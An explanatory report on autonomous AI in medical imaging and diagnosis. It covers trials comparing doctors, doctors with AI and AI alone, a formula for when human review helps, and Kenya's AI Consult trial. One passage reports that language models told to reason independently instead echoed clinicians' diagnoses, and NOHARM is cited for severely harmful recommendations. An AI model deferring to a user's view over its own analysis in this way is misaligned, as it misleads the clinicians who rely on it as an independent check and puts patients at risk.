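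The published miss rates also come from the company. AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI* reports its claim of 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors across more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites. If a fifth of those X-rays were abnormal, 99% sensitivity would mean about 1,000 abnormal images reported as healthy. All of the missed abnormalities would have to be trivial, such as old healed rib fractures, for none of the errors to be clinically relevant. That is possible, but the result depends on who judged the errors and how they looked for them. Oxipit has since claimed more than 99.9% sensitivity in independent validations, which would cut the 1,000 to fewer than 100.

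DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, does a similar job for skin lesions. It analyses a magnified photograph of a mole or other lesion that a GP has referred as possible cancer. When used autonomously, it can discharge patients whose lesions it classes as harmless and send the others to a dermatologist. In 2025 it received a European certificate in Class III, the highest risk class. That year the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England, also recommended it for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence.

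A missed melanoma can be fatal, and a biopsy is the surest way to know what a lesion is. Patients whom DERM discharges do not normally have one, so a low number of known misses may be partly due to how few cleared lesions have been biopsied. The photograph also shows only the lesion that worried the GP, while a dermatologist who sees the patient in person might notice a worse one elsewhere on the body.

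### Rajpurkar and Topol's argument for separate roles

In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol made a general case for dividing the work between AI and doctors. The journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, summarised the editorial in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

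Most hospitals that use AI in radiology show its findings to a radiologist, who has to combine them with their own opinion. Rajpurkar and Topol think this is where things go wrong. Radiologists reject good advice and accept bad advice because they can't tell which is which, and several studies have failed to find the expected gain from the combination. If the AI and the radiologist each do a separate part of the job, the radiologist no longer has to decide whom to believe. Rajpurkar and Topol propose three ways to arrange this:

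- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Only the third arrangement takes the doctor out of a patient's case. The first may not solve the problem it is meant to solve, because a radiologist can be misled as easily by an AI summary that leaves out a previous cancer as by a wrong mark on the scan. Rajpurkar and Topol accept that AI needs to handle this kind of context much better before hospitals use it widely, according to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*. They also reject complete automation and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' outcomes. Rajpurkar has a commercial interest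 in the field as co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*.

MASAI is mixed evidence for the editorial's view. The trial divided cases, but it also had radiologists combine their judgment with the AI's scores and marks, which the editorial warns against, and it still found more cancers. No group had only the sorting or only the marks, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

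An earlier study of German mammograms supports dividing cases more directly. The AI cleared the images it was most confident about and passed the rest to radiologists, whom it also assisted. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the AI alone had 84.6% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, and the average radiologist had 87.2% and 93.4%. The divided system did better than both, with 89.8% and 94.4%, and could have cleared 63% of examinations in one test set. So an AI that is worse than radiologists overall can still improve the system if it handles the easy cases well enough. But the images were old, and Health Imaging notes that a joint first author worked for Vara, which sells the software.

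*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* gives another reason to combine the two, which is that their errors only partly overlap. People miss things when tired or distracted, while AI makes mistakes with unfamiliar patients or missing context. But one can catch the other's mistake only if both examine the same image. If the AI clears a case alone, no radiologist can spot a tumour it missed. Letting AI clear cases alone is therefore justified only if it is almost never wrong when it is confident.

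Topol has since described a different arrangement in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine* (2026). He sees the next step as AI doing the whole first review of an image and writing a full report that a supervising physician can check. That brings back the problem of when to trust the AI, now at the end of the process, when the physician checks the report.

### New York hospitals propose dropping the first read

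Mitchell Katz, who heads NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, proposed dividing cases in much the same way at a *Crain's New York Business* forum on 25 March 2026. He said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if the regulations changed. *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, in Radiology Business, reports that he wants AI to read scans such as mammograms first, with radiologists checking only the abnormal ones. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, said this would be a "game-changer".

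In support, David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said that for women who aren't at high risk, a negative result from his system's AI is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But breast cancer is rare in any one screening round. In MASAI, clearing every woman without looking at her mammogram would have been wrong only 70 to 80 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure would still be a large improvement on that, if it holds up. To judge it, one would need to know how many of the women tested had cancer and how long those with negative results were followed.

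Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that any attempt at AI-only reading "would immediately result in patient harm and death". The Doctors Council (2026), a union whose members work in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen physicians' judgment, not replace it. Jack Brunner, director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called the idea unrealistic and unhelpful, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School drew a comparison with flying, telling Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that even knowing the data, he would choose a plane with two pilots and AI over one with AI alone.

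Suhail's prediction is too sweeping for low-risk mammograms, given the Córdoba results. It is more persuasive against Katz's talk of replacing "a great deal" of radiologists, because they also read CT and MRI scans for hundreds of conditions. Succi's analogy explains why patients may want a human backup, but it depends on the backup making them safer, which is the point in dispute.

MASAI gives Katz less support than its headline results suggest. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so the saving he wants has to come from removing the only reader rather than a second one. His argument about access is also weaker than the one for eye screening, because a woman has to come in for her mammogram whoever reads it. Cheaper or faster reading could still help if a shortage of radiologists limits appointments, and a hospital could check that before asking for a change in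 the law.

Radiology societies have been wary of this use for years. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and RSNA once asked the FDA to hold off on creating an approval route for autonomous AI, including software that identifies normal scans. They argued that such software often performs poorly on varied groups of patients, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Their members' income depends on reading scans, but hospitals can test this objection with their own data.

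### Finding the misses

As with the eye test, the AI's false alarms soon become apparent but its misses don't. Breast screening can find the misses later, because women return for another round and cancer registries record any diagnosis in between. But this is slow. MASAI screened its last participants in December 2022 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. A hospital that waits that long to discover an error could send home thousands more women whose scans the AI has misread in the same way.

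Patients who have a chest X-ray often have no repeat scheduled. If ChestLink clears an X-ray that shows a small tumour, the patient may go to another hospital with a cough a year later. The miss will become known only if someone then finds the old X-ray, sees the tumour and reports the error.

Hospitals could instead have radiologists re-read a random sample of cleared images. This works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. Suppose the AI really does miss 3 cancers in every 10,000 mammograms it clears. Even with perfect auditors, an audit of 1,000 would find none about three times out of four. Re-reading 10,000 and finding no missed cancers would only just support, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3 in 10,000. Auditors would also miss some cancers, since two radiologists without AI found only 73.8% of the cancers in MASAI. Re-reading the cleared images with the highest AI risk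 scores would find more misses per hour, but would overlook cancers in images with very low scores.

Testing the software on old X-rays, as Oxipit does before installation, has a similar weakness if the original radiologist's report is taken as the correct answer. A tumour that both the radiologist and the software missed would count as a correct all-clear. Linking cleared images to later diagnoses, including those made at other hospitals, is a better check. The ACR says it has published a framework for Assess-AI, a registry that helps practices monitor imaging AI, and approved a practice standard for such AI at its 2026 meeting. Monitoring can reveal a sudden change, such as a doubling in the share of images the software clears after a new scanner is installed. The registry would still need data on patients' outcomes to count the misses.

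### The work that remains

Removing the normal images changes the work of those who read the rest. In Córdoba, radiologists using the AI strategy read about a third of the mammograms, so they found cancer in roughly one in 50 of those they read, compared with one in 160 under ordinary reading. This could make them more alert, which was the reason for showing MASAI's radiologists the risk scores. It also means their day has fewer easy cases and more borderline ones.

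The percentage of reading time saved is probably smaller than the percentage of readings saved. Normal images are usually the quickest to read, so a hospital that removes 40% of its chest X-rays from radiologists' workload will save less than 40% of the reading time. MASAI's 44% reduction was in readings, not hours, and the AI group also had 65 more consensus meetings, each requiring two radiologists. A manager who cuts staff by the same percentage as readings could leave the remaining radiologists with harder cases and less time for each.

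Trainees also need normal images, because they learn to recognise disease partly by seeing how much healthy people vary. A hospital that lets software clear its normal scans would need to set some aside for trainees to read, which would use up part of the time saved. Rajpurkar suggests that a trauma centre could have AI read chest X-rays first overnight and have the doctor read them first when teaching.

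## Diagnosis experiments: AI alone against doctors with AI

Reading a mammogram is one narrow task. A doctor seeing a sick patient has to ask the right questions, think of diseases that could explain the answers, choose tests that distinguish between those diseases, and decide on treatment. LLMs can now attempt all of this, at least in written cases. In August 2026, four authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI alone will soon do this work better than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI.

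### The JAMA essay and its authors' investments

Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Penn research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Khosla's son Neal. The Khoslas stand to gain if the paper is right. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal runs, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

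Such conflicts of interest are common. Prasad's *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs* claims that people who profit from what they recommend write the vast majority of the journal's essays. This conflict can still do harm, and it is a good reason to look closely at the evidence. Curai itself still employs doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, though the law probably requires them for prescriptions.

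The argument has three steps:

1. LLMs already match or beat doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose their own skills.
3. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, a doctor who steps in to correct its mistakes will make the results worse.

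From this, Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They exclude surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures that robots cannot yet perform alone.

The third step matters most. Without it, better AI could simply mean better-equipped doctors, which is what most of the profession expects.

The essay cites two comparisons in which AI diagnosed far more accurately than doctors. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine doctors did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. A Microsoft system with an $8,000 budget was right about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, at 19.1% lower cost per case. But those doctors worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would have in a hospital, so the comparison probably exaggerates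 the AI's advantage over ordinary practice.

One cited trial did involve real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under usual care. This is impressive, but adjusting the dose of one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing an unexplained illness. In 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product for similar work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, clinicians set its targets and limits, and it can withhold advice or tell a patient to seek help.

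The essay also acknowledges a few studies since 2024 in which doctors matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features and on paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes.

### Goh's trial: doctors with GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave each an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients but were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

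For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 percentage points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. When the researchers gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, it scored 92%.

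The researchers used GPT-4 better than the doctors did. Goh and colleagues wrote and refined the prompt for the AI-alone test in advance, while the doctors had to devise their own prompts, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM at most once before. The AI-alone score of 92% therefore partly reflects what GPT-4 could do for a skilled user.

It is also based on only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over unaided doctors was 2 to 30 points. The scoring may also have favoured software because it awarded points for spelling out the evidence, which an LLM does in seconds and a doctor with nine minutes per case may cut short.

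The trial shows that doctors don't automatically diagnose better when they have access to an AI that outperforms them, but it does not show that they overruled correct advice. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions and never seen its best answer, or they may have seen it and stuck with their first impression. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test these explanations. Only the second explanation fits the essay's claim that doctors make things worse when they correct AI.

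Goh and colleagues also warned against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is weak evidence of how current models would perform, but doctors who have a good tool may still not use it well.

### Everett's trial and four others

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of GPT-4 with instructions to work as a diagnostic partner, so doctors didn't need to write a clever prompt. Seventy doctors pasted the written cases into it. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the doctors answered first and then pasted in their answers, and the AI compared these with its own and commented on both.

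Doctors scored 75% with their usual resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 90% according to the preprint's abstract and 87% according to its results section. With either figure, the AI's lead over doctors working with it was not statistically significant, but the trial had only 30 AI-alone answers and could easily have missed a real difference.

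Everett's doctors gained 7 to 10 points, while Goh's had gained 2 using a model from the same family. Better instructions probably explain part of the difference, but the two trials had different doctors, and more of those in Everett's trial, a year later, used LLMs regularly. The second-opinion group shows the AI's contribution most clearly, because the same doctors answered before and after seeing its comments. Their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

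Other experiments have made the same three-way comparison. Goh's group ran a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors decided what to do next for patients in five cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 improved their scores but added about two minutes per case. McDuff and colleagues tested a Google model with 20 internal medicine doctors, and *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, lists their results. The most recent experiment, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases.

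| Experiment | What the score measures | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, first trial | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh, second trial | Decisions about what to do next | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% or 90% |
| Nephrology trial | Correct diagnosis among three suggestions | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

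In all five experiments, doctors scored higher with AI than without it, as Friedman's theorem predicts, and AI alone scored highest. These results support the essay more than its critics usually acknowledge. AI alone's lead over doctors with AI ranged from almost nothing in Goh's second trial to about 20 points in the nephrology trial, and seems to depend on the task and how people use the software.

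These experiments are limited because the doctor and the AI worked from the same prepared case, so the doctor had no extra information to contribute. If the AI reasons better than the doctor about identical facts, the doctor can contribute little and may introduce mistakes. In a clinic, the doctor might notice that the patient is struggling for breath, or know that she never complains unless something is badly wrong.

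### Brodeur's emergency cases

Brodeur and colleagues answered one objection to these trials by using ordinary hospital records. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes their study, published in *Science* in 2026. They took 76 cases from a Boston emergency department and gave OpenAI's o1-preview the information available when each patient arrived, such as vital signs and a brief history. The model named the exact diagnosis or something very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending doctors.

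That is 51 patients for the model and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. The study is strong evidence that AI can make sense of untidy notes, but two doctors are too few to represent the profession. They were also working from notes, without being able to see or question the patients. A triage nurse mainly has to judge which patients cannot wait, which is a different skill from diagnosing the disease.

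The model did even better in two of the study's other experiments. It scored 97% on diagnostic reasoning, where doctors scored 74%, and 89% on management reasoning, where doctors scored 34%. The results of Brodeur and colleagues support the first step of the essay's argument, but they do not test the third, because the study did not include a group of doctors working with the model.

### Reviews of human-AI teams

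The main evidence for the third step is the review by Vaccaro and colleagues mentioned earlier, which pooled 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Teamwork between people and AI tended to hurt performance when the AI was the stronger partner. This is an average across many tasks, and individual teams can do much better or worse.

In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, doctors with AI performed seven percentage points better than doctors alone, but Hindustan Times reports that fewer than half of the teams beat both the doctor and the AI working separately. Some did beat both, which suggests that a doctor does not always worsen the results of a better AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* notes that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case on to the other.

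*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer review focused on LLMs, also found that doctors with AI did not always beat AI alone. It describes the evidence as highly uncertain.

All these comparisons are a little unfair to the doctor-AI team. Researchers identify the better partner, doctor or AI, after seeing the results, so its score may include some luck, whereas a hospital has to choose beforehand.

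Emanuel and his co-authors also draw on chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and computers. The example suggests that teams can become obsolete, but also that they can stay ahead for years after the computer becomes stronger than the human. Chess is also easier for a computer than diagnosis, because every fact it needs is on the board.

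### Why doctors misuse good advice

The essay attributes much of the problem to algorithm aversion. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even when told it is more accurate. The tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk in which Rajpurkar described the results. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at separating diseased images from healthy ones, and its probability estimates were more accurate than those of 90%. Yet on average the radiologists became no more accurate when they could see its predictions.

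The main reason was that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Rajpurkar calls automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia and the AI puts it at 80%. If the AI has the better record, the radiologist should move most of the way to 80%, but might only move to 35%.

The average also hid gains and losses. AI helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore lead them to follow more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice. Doctors in other experiments have instead trusted AI too much and accepted wrong advice.

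### A formula for whether review helps

Suppose an AI makes a decision and a doctor reviews it. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overturns. Without review, the AI's accuracy is 1 − *e*. With review, the final decision is right if the AI was right and the doctor left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and the doctor corrected it:

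accuracy with review = (1 − *e*) × (1 − *w*) + *e* × *c*.

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

The left side is the share of all cases in which the doctor corrects an AI error, and the right side is the share in which the doctor overturns a right answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients as the AI improves, assuming the doctor corrects 40% of the AI's errors and overturns 5% of its right answers.

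| AI's error rate | AI's errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Correct without review | Correct with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 800 (80%) | 840 (84%) |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 900 (90%) | 895 (89.5%) |
| 1% | 4 | About 50 | 990 (99%) | About 945 (94.5%) |

The doctor is equally skilled in each row. As the AI gets better, the doctor has fewer errors to catch and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. In this example, the doctor's review stops helping when the AI's error rate falls below about 11%. Emanuel made the same point to Southwick in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

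The assumption that doctors would keep overturning 5% of right answers is weak. A doctor who knows that the AI errs once in 100 cases might intervene only with a very good reason, such as a drug allergy missing from the record. To break even, this doctor could overturn no more than about one right answer in 250. Some doctors might manage that, but a doctor who intervenes so rarely may also stop looking for errors, which would lower *c*.

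The experiments so far don't establish *c* and *w* in practice. Goh and Everett mostly measured how well doctors diagnose with AI's help, not how well they approve or veto decisions the AI has already made. A hospital would need to measure both rates for each task, using cases whose correct answers it has confirmed independently.

### Weighing errors by harm

The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes can do far more harm than others. Suppose the AI is deciding whether people with chest pain can go home, and its errors are mistaking heart attacks for indigestion. When the doctor wrongly overrules it, a patient with indigestion stays overnight for blood tests.

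If each missed heart attack counts as five units of harm and each needless night in hospital counts as one, an AI working alone with a 10% error rate misses 100 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, for 500 units. A doctor reviewing its decisions catches 40 of those heart attacks but keeps 45 patients in hospital for a needless night. That leaves 60 missed heart attacks and 45 needless nights, or 345 units. The doctor's review lowers accuracy from 90% to 89.5% but reduces harm by 31%.

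At this error rate, review is better than AI alone whenever the errors it fixes are at least 13% worse than the ones it creates. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the errors fixed must be more than 12 times worse. A missed heart attack could be that much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital, but for many ordinary decisions the difference would be smaller.

The severity of mistakes can also weaken the case for a doctor's review. With a 20% error rate, review fixes 80 mistakes and creates 40, but it would still do more harm than good if the new mistakes were on average more than twice as serious as those it fixed. That might happen if the doctor dismissed correct warnings of sepsis.

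We can't settle this from Goh's and Everett's scores, because their marking schemes give no extra weight to dangerous mistakes. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a test called NOHARM, which measures harm directly using 100 real cases that family doctors had sent to specialists. Across 31 LLMs, recommendations with the potential for severe harm occurred in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's results on other medical tests only moderately predicted how safe it was, so a hospital cannot rely on a high diagnostic score to show that a model is safe.

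### Written cases and real patients

Topol replied to the essay that AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real medical practice. Emanuel accepts that few of them did, and told Southwick that the absence of rules on regulation, liability and payment prevents better trials. He is probably right about the obstacle, but the claim is still untested. Hospitals could also learn a good deal without new laws by running the AI silently alongside ordinary care and comparing its decisions with what later happened to the patients.

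This objection most weakens the claim that AI is better at gathering information, because in a written case someone has already picked out the relevant facts. TecnoAndroid reports that John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, cites a February 2026 study in which most patients could not communicate well enough with LLMs to benefit from the models' knowledge. An AI might recognise a blood clot in the lung from a written summary but miss it when a patient mentions only her sore calf. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that his prediction is about the next four years.

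Sumant Ranji, a physician, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that in medicine's long effort to improve quality, doing better on things that are easy to measure has often failed to make patients healthier. A correct diagnosis is one step in a patient's care, and it does little good if no treatment exists or the patient can't afford it.

His example is a trial in Kenya where AI improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failure. The AI assisted clinicians, so the result is as much a problem for supporters of augmentation as it is for Emanuel. Neither side can assume that better recorded diagnoses and treatment plans will lead to better health.

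### The AMA's and Wachter's objections

The AMA insists that doctors must stay involved. Whyte told Owens he doubts that people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. He also argued that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, which he called an art.

Whyte is right that the five tasks leave out much of a doctor's work, such as helping a frail patient decide whether an operation is worth the risk. But his chest pain example relies on most people's first reaction, and the answer should depend on which option misses fewer heart attacks. The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, since AI might replace its members.

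Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a position between the two. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He agrees with Emanuel that humans sometimes make the result worse, but he compares doctors to doormen. People expected automatic doors to replace doormen, but luxury buildings still employ them because they also take in parcels and listen to residents' complaints.

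The comparison with a doorman explains why patients may still want a doctor, but it doesn't show that the doctor should be able to overrule the AI's diagnosis. Prasad suggests pairing AI with a nurse who has an excellent bedside manner, which would keep the human contact without keeping the oncologist's job as it is. On the evidence from written cases, doctors aided by AI, whom Wachter ranks highest, are not yet the most accurate. To justify his ranking, they would have to beat AI alone with real patients, and they have a better chance of doing so when they can examine the patient and add their own information.

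### Better teamwork instead of removing the doctor

If review fails because doctors too often override the AI's good decisions, one remedy is to have them review fewer, as in Rajpurkar's proposal to divide cases between AI and doctors. He also proposes letting doctors see the AI's advice only when they are unsure themselves.

The formula shows why it could help to have the doctor review only the cases where the AI is unsure. Suppose the AI with a 10% error rate is confident about 800 of 1,000 patients and wrong about 20 of them. It is unsure about the other 200 and wrong about 80. The same doctor as before now reviews only those 200, corrects 32 errors and overturns 6 right answers. Accuracy rises to 92.6%, compared with 90% for the AI alone and 89.5% when the doctor reviews everyone. However, nobody checks the 20 confident errors, which matters most if they are dangerous.

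Another option is to change when the doctor sees the advice. In Everett's trial, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second, though overall scores did not differ significantly. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested help during the consultation, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. However, a doctor who sees a wrong suggestion early may never think of the right diagnosis.

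*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a second opinion on 82 difficult cases of hormone disorder. Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis before reading the AI's. When they had been wrong and the AI disagreed, they switched to the correct diagnosis 35% to 47% of the time. They also sometimes switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. The AI was less accurate than the study's one senior specialist, ranking the correct diagnosis first in 57% of cases compared with the specialist's 66%.

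The doctor's opinion can also mislead the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but judging by the transcripts, it didn't. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) investigated this using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models, comparing each model's answer when given only the case with its answer after reading a doctor's notes.

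When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models were 5.4 percentage points less likely on average to include it. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. Notes from an expert made the models 20.4 points more likely on average to include the correct diagnosis, but those notes contained it, so some of the gain probably came from copying. In data from Everett's trial, the share of AI answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's list rose from 8.3% to 79.4% once the AI had seen the list.

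A doctor will feel more confident when the AI agrees, even if it has only repeated the doctor's diagnosis. The simplest safeguard is to have the software record its diagnosis before it receives the doctor's. If it must receive the doctor's first, telling it that the doctor is unsure may help. In Lopez and colleagues' tests, this recovered accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones.

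## AI Consult in Kenya: an assistant tested on patient outcomes

Most of the diagnosis experiments measured only a doctor's written answer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues gave an AI assistant to half the clinicians at a chain of Kenyan clinics, then phoned thousands of patients to find out whether they had recovered. They reported the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The assistant, AI Consult, reads clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes. It is a clear case of augmentation because the clinician can dismiss any warning.

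Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs the clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes independently. Sub-Saharan Africa has only about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, so an officer often has no senior colleague to ask. The fair comparison for AI Consult is therefore an officer working without a senior colleague's help.

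### How the alerts work

An officer types the patient's complaint, examination findings, tests, diagnosis and medicines into an electronic record. Each time the officer moves on from one of these fields, the system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It adds a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems. The answer comes back in about three seconds, in one of three colours:

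- Green is a tick, meaning that the AI found no problem.
- Yellow is a bell for a moderate concern, which the officer can open or leave.
- Red is a pop-up for a serious concern. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described one yellow alert. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The alert flagged his raised heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, which the AI could not do, and heard an abnormal sound. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

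The timing of the advice matters too. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda initially considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

Officers remain responsible for every diagnosis and prescription, including those the AI influenced. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the product fell outside its remit.

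### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

Staff from Penda and OpenAI ran the first large study. OpenAI, whose model was being tested, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. For the other half, the AI ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The study covered about 40,000 visits.

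OpenAI selected 108 physicians, who rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, which began in March, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, by this panel's standards, officers made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the AI and 29% with it. They made treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the AI, and still did in about 49% with it.

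The panel saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. Longer notes could make the same care look better, which may explain some of the improvement. When two physicians on the panel rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Random disagreement tends to make a real effect harder to detect.

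The AI made little difference until Penda pushed officers to use it. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. Officers with the AI also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it, though they may partly have learned how to write notes that avoided alerts.

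Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond.

### The trial's main result

The later trial had more independent backing. The Gates Foundation funded it, and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

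Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

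| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

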